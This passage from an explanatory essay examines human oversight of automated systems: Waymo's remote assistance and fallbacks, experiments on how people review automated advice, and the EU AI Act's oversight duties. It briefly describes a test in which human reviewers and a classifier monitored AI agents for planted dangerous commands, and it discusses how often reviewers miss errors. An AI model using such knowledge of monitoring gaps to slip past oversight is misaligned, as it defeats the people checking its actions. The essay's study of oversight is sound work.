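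The software could also account for the length of the queue. When answers become slow, it should keep waiting if it is in front of a school bus, but not at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because its own decision to treat the junction as a four-way stop is nearly as good as an assistant's. The simple formula would also need to change, because a queue isn't memoryless. A car that has waited nine minutes in a ten-minute queue is about to get its answer, so giving up makes little sense.

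### Stopping is not always a safe fallback

Stopping to wait for a person can do more harm on a road than in an office, where it inconveniences colleagues, because a stopped car can block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and active traffic lanes. He argues that the industry standard for levels of driving automation should set a minimum for an acceptable fallback. In his view, a car meets the definition of Level 4, at which the system handles its own failures, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitably safe state while it waits for help. He did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait.

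During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking is a better fallback than stopping in a junction, but a car has to do it before traffic closes in around it. In some cases police officers and firefighters, who had not agreed to act as the fallback, ended up dealing with the stalled cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) records that the city and Waymo later agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

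### Giving advice or driving

Waymo says its remote assistants don't drive. Some US-based staff can move a stopped car forward at 3 km/h to get it out of a traffic lane, but the company told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used this outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) as a last resort, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

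Connection delay makes remote driving riskier at higher speeds. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. If video took that long to reach a remote driver and the brake command took as long to return, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel 2.2 metres before it responded, plus the distance it covered while the driver reacted. At 60 miles per hour, the delay alone would add more than 13 metres. A car that asks for advice but steers itself avoids most of this problem, since it can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits.

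Koopman rejects the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that someone who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, and that even an accelerator pedal is only one input to a modern car's computer. The Austin case partly supports him, because the assistant's one-word answer apparently determined whether the car moved. But the distinction still matters for design, because an assistant who supplies a fact needs a clear view of the scene, while a remote driver also needs a fast connection and continuous attention.

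Remote staff also have other duties. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### Drivers who have to take the wheel

Some automated cars instead ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Waymo's don't, because a Level 4 system has to come to a safe stop without a driver's help. A driver who takes over has to steer and brake as well as respond to the request, often while the car is moving fast.

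At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres a second. If its sensors detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, the driver has 7.2 seconds to look up, understand the problem, take the wheel and brake or change lanes. Suppose drivers need 4 seconds on average, but one in ten needs 8. One driver in ten would then be too late, even though the average is well under 7.2 seconds. Designers therefore have to plan for drivers who respond slowly, and measure the time until they are driving safely, not just until they touch the wheel. Grid agents that warn of a blackout can aim to give half an hour's notice, but a car's sensors can't detect hazards that early.

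The waiting-time rule doesn't suit this case well. It relies on the harm from waiting growing gradually, but here the harm is small until the last point at which the car can still stop and then becomes enormous. The software should start braking before that point whether or not the driver has responded.

One advantage of driver takeover over remote assistance is that each car has its own driver to ask, so a power cut that leaves many cars needing help at once doesn't create a queue. Remote assistance lets a company operate with far fewer people, but those people can become a bottleneck.

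### What the designer has to settle in advance

| | Electric Elves | Waymo's remote assistance | A driver taking the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has control during the wait? | The user has the decision until the agent takes it back | The car's software | The software, until the driver has taken over |
| What context does the person need? | The meeting, and the choices to attend, delay or cancel | Live and recorded video, the software's picture of the scene, a specific question | The hazard, the car's speed and the traffic around it |
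| By when? | Before waiting costs more than the likely gain | Before the stopped car obstructs others | Before the last point at which the car can stop |
| What if nobody answers? | Postpone the meeting or decide | Proceed if safe, otherwise pull over out of traffic | Brake and stop, if possible off the road |

The table lists design requirements, which the real systems didn't always meet. The first row has to be clear to both sides. If a user replies "I'm coming" just after Friday has cancelled the meeting, the window should show that the decision is no longer open. An answer should also expire when the scene changes. "The lane is clear" may stop being true two seconds after an assistant sends it, so Waymo's software keeps checking after it receives advice.

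The designer should test the fallback with the whole fleet at once, because 300 cars in the same district may not all find an empty parking space. The emergency line should also have its own staff, because when a surge strands the cars, people will also call to have them moved.

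## Experiments on how well people review automated advice

The remote assistant in Austin answered the car quickly but incorrectly. A fast reply doesn't help if the person misjudges the situation or the software's proposal. Experiments can measure how often people misjudge automated advice, because the researchers know which advice was right.

### When a review does more harm than good

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision at rate e. A reviewer corrects a share c of these errors but spoils a share f of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

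e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of its errors, the remaining errors make up 2 per cent of all decisions. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct decisions, that adds 2.85 percentage points. The total error rate is then 4.85 per cent, only slightly below the agent's original 5 per cent, even though the reviewer corrected most of the agent's errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes only 1 per cent of the correct decisions, the total falls to 2.95 per cent.

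Rearranging the formula shows that a review reduces errors only if e is greater than f/(c + f). A reviewer who reduces errors now may therefore add errors once engineers improve the agent. The table assumes that c stays at 60 per cent.

| Agent's error rate | Final rate if f is 3% | Final rate if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 2.95% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The formula treats all errors as equally serious. On a grid, a missed error might cause a blackout, while a spoiled decision might only cause some unnecessary switching. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the first reviewer is worth having whenever the agent's error rate is above about 0.5 per cent.

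Correcting an error also requires both noticing it and finding the right alternative. A reviewer who notices 75 per cent of the errors and finds the right alternative for 80 per cent of those has a c, the share of errors corrected, of 60 per cent.

### Trust, reliance and two meanings of over-reliance

A questionnaire about trust can't measure c or f. The GridOptions evaluation, for example, measured operators' trust but not how many bad plans they would catch.

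To measure reliance, researchers often ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four groups.

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

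When the first decision and the advice agree, the final decision doesn't reveal whether the person relied on the advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which over-reliance means accepting any incorrect advice. This can give a very different figure. Suppose people receive wrong advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. They had answered 60 correctly by themselves and switch to the wrong answer on 15 of those. On the other 40, they had already made the same mistake as the software and keep their answer. Their over-reliance is 55 per cent under the broad definition (55 of 100) and 25 per cent under the narrow one (15 of 60). The error formula needs the broad figure, because c is the share of errors that people didn't accept, here 45 per cent, but the narrow figure is better for judging whether the advice itself misled people.

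### A suggestion box in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested whether AI advice helped people run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They report 47 participants, but list 23 in the group without the AI and 25 in the group with it, which adds up to 48. All were students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

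Both groups saw written procedures on the screen. The AI group also had a suggestion box that showed the fault, the steps to take and a setting for the controls. A probabilistic model built from the plant's physics calculated a safe range for the setting, and a learned agent picked an exact value. When pressure fell in the methanol tank, for example, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the exact value was 5.6. If the learned agent's value was outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

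People with the suggestion box reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and kept closer to the prescribed settings, but the final state of the plant was nearly the same in both groups. In the hardest scenario, alarms piled up and the control room couldn't fix the original fault. The researchers saw that participants with the AI struggled there to recover the plant and follow the suggestions precisely, and the two groups did not differ significantly in speed.

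According to the paper's results section, the group without the AI performed better overall, but according to its discussion, the group with the AI did. The discussion is probably right, because the researchers graded overall performance by recovery time, which was shorter with the AI. A higher number in the results may have meant a worse grade.

Average workload ratings were lower with the AI, but only frustration, one of the questionnaire's six components, fell significantly. According to the abstract, the AI improved situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, but according to the results and discussion, it got worse. When the researchers questioned participants during the task, the AI group scored significantly lower. The participants' own ratings afterwards did not differ significantly, which suggests they may not have noticed that they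 understood less.

Abbas and colleagues treated the software's suggestions as ideal and included no deliberately wrong ones. A participant who copied every number without thinking would have done very well, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch a mistake. Checking the advice may slow operators down. One participant who compared the suggestions with the written procedures took longer to recover and had more alarms than another who relied on the AI. This compares only two people, but a company that wants operators to check advice has to allow time for it.

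### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers direct planes so that they don't pass too close to each other. In an experiment reported in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014), controllers judged advice that appeared to come from software but actually came from people. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in more detail.

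Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved simulated conflicts by hand. Three weeks later, they saw the same conflicts again, but the researchers had rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the exit points to disguise them. This time the controllers received advice, presented as automated, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

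| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (25 per cent). *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8 per cent), which does not change the conclusion.

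The 25 per cent of rejections may reflect people making different choices on different days rather than distrust of machines. A controller who picks one solution 85 per cent of the time and another 15 per cent of the time would make the same choice on two occasions only about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). If controllers reject whatever they wouldn't choose that day, this inconsistency alone would produce the observed rejections.

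The rejections don't measure f either, because every piece of advice would have resolved its conflict, and a controller who rejected it could choose another safe solution. Such a rejection takes some time but doesn't necessarily turn a correct decision into an error.

Traffic had as large an effect on acceptance as authorship did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, heavy traffic would make them less likely to wrongly reject good advice but more likely to miss bad advice.

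The researchers also varied what happened if a controller didn't answer. In some runs the advice lapsed (human in the loop), and in others the software carried it out (human on the loop). This made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds.

### Accepting advice despite disagreeing with it

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find the cause of the rejections. The controllers met the same conflict four times. Ten of them solved it the same way every time on at least one of four measures, such as whether they sent one plane behind or in front of the other. They were less consistent in the details. These findings support inconsistency as one explanation for the rejections, and also mean that a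 replayed solution might not have represented a controller's usual style.

In a second test, five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the label could hardly have affected what they did. But they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. A separate trust questionnaire showed no difference between the sources. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

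Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. The usual explanations are that people think the software is more likely to be right or want to save effort. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) draw on four studies modelled on research into social conformity to propose that people may also feel pressure to follow an algorithm because their organisation treats it as legitimate. If so, training reviewers to spot errors would be only part of the remedy, because they must also feel free to act on what they find.

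Good advice can still help people despite automation bias. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would fly too close together, making some decisions alone and others with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Correct advice made people more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate or slower. The researchers' model suggests that the advice held back the opposite answer without replacing people's own judgement.

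People using software advice can still be right more often than either they or the software would be alone, even if wrong advice makes them less accurate. Suppose people are right 85 per cent of the time by themselves, 95 per cent after correct advice and 70 per cent after wrong advice. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, they will be right 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent of the time.

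### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Performance fell on tasks that involved making decisions, and the results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI at a task and hurt when the AI was better.

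The error formula offers one way to understand this. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task will probably struggle to tell when the AI is wrong, so their c is low and even a small f makes the combination worse than the AI alone.

Comparing people working with AI against the better of the person alone and the AI alone is a strict test. Researchers learn which one is better only from the experiment's own results, and picking the higher of two uncertain scores makes the benchmark slightly too high. People with AI generally outperformed people alone, and that comparison may matter more to a hospital or grid company that isn't allowed to remove the person.

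The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI they tested is now outdated. The warning still applies, however, because better AI outperforms the reviewer on more tasks. Anthropic's 2026 test of planted dangerous commands is consistent with this, as its human reviewers caught only six that an automatic classifier had missed. A grid operator may still do better than those reviewers, because operators often have information that the software lacks. MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the meta-analysis's three authors work, likewise lists tasks at which people outperform AI among the most promising for combining the two.

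### Explanations and confidence displays

A clearer explanation should help a reviewer see why advice is wrong, but experiments often measure only whether people accept the advice. Westin and colleagues gave nine trainees two displays of the same traffic. One showed every combination of speed and direction that would keep a plane clear of other planes, while the other showed only the directions that were safe at the plane's current speed. The trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but much better for understanding the advice. The fuller display didn't change how often they accepted advice, though with 36 decisions in all, the test could have missed a modest effect.

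An explanation that raises acceptance can also be harmful. Westin and colleagues cite research in which well-designed explanations concealed the automation's errors. The EU's MAHALO project tested more transparent displays with working controllers, and CORDIS points out that transparency might lower acceptance if the automation were poor. That would be a success, because people would be rejecting bad advice. An explanation should make people accept more good advice and less bad advice, and a test must include both kinds to show whether it does. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, showing explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

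They found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence either. In principle, showing it could help a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and marks 200 decisions as uncertain, including 40 of the errors. A reviewer with a c of 60 per cent and an f of 3 per cent who checks only those 200 will correct 24 errors and spoil about 5 good decisions. That leaves about 31 errors, compared with 48 or 49 if the same reviewer checks everything. But the reviewer does not check the ten errors that the agent failed to mark as uncertain, and these may include the most dangerous ones.

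The calculation also depends on the confidence scores being informative and on reviewers interpreting them correctly, which is difficult when events are rare. Suppose one hour in 100 has an overload, and software detects 95 per cent of overloads but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe hours. Only about 16 per cent of its warnings will be right. A reviewer who thinks of the software as "95 per cent accurate" will trust those warnings far too much. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls the human side of this problem base rate neglect.

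### Deciding first

People judge more independently when asked to decide before they see the advice. But in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, seeing the model's forecast first helped weak forecasters, and deciding first removes that help.

The gain depends on how well the person settles disagreements with the software. Suppose a person is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and the software on 5 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 14 per cent of decisions and both be wrong on 0.5 per cent. If the person settles 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 3.3 per cent, lower than the software's 5 per cent. If they settle only 60 per cent correctly, it is 6.1 per cent.

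A person who has committed to an answer may also defend it against the software's advice, which is right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. Deciding twice also takes time, which an air traffic controller with 15 seconds doesn't have. The method therefore suits evening planning better than emergencies, and it works better for reviewers who have information the software lacks.

### Practice with planted errors

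A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in routine work. Real errors may be too rare to give a precise estimate. If an agent makes ten errors a year and the reviewer catches six, the true detection rate could be between about 26 and 88 per cent. If the company plants 100 errors and the reviewer catches 60, the range narrows to 50 to 70 per cent.

There is less evidence that planted errors make people better reviewers. Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command per session, but the purpose was to measure their attention, not train it. Regular practice with feedback might keep people alert. It could also make them suspicious of good advice, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model make mistakes were less willing to use it. The company should tell reviewers afterwards which errors it planted, and measure how many correct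 decisions they wrongly change as well as how many errors they catch. It must also ensure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer misses it.

Another approach is to detect when a reviewer is struggling. Abbas and colleagues trained software on plant data, alarms and screen use to predict which participants would fail in the hardest scenario, and report an accuracy of 95.8 per cent. When it predicts a failure, the software could offer to take over part of the work, but the researchers have not yet tested whether that would help.

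### Human review in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, especially when a system gives recommendations. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

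In electricity supply, the duties cover AI used as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes such a component as one that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but isn't necessary for the system to function. That probably excludes software that makes ordinary sales-style demand forecasts or schedules a household's washing. Software that prevents overloads is more likely to be covered, but this depends largely on its exact purpose and on whether it meets the Act's definition of AI, which leaves out some simpler rule-based software.

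These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

There are good reasons for the law to keep a person involved. An operator may know about a storm or a failed switch that the software has no data on, and someone with the power to stop a system can limit the damage from a failure its designers didn't foresee. A named person can also explain a decision to those it affects. Working air traffic controllers seem to want this role. CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in the MAHALO trials were open to the machine-learning system but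 reluctant to act on its proposals without inspecting them first.

The case against relying on human review is that a company can provide a trained reviewer, a warning about automation bias and a stop button while most errors still get through. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. Article 14 sets no minimum for c and no maximum for f. Article 15 requires makers to state how accurate the system is, but not how accurate it is together with its reviewer. If regulators treat the reviewer as proof of safety, makers may put less effort into automatic checks that would catch more errors.

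Companies could answer much of this objection by testing their reviewers as they test their software. A grid company might report that its engineers corrected 62 of 100 planted errors last quarter and spoiled 9 of 900 sound plans. If the agent were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the final error rate would be about 2.9 per cent, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.
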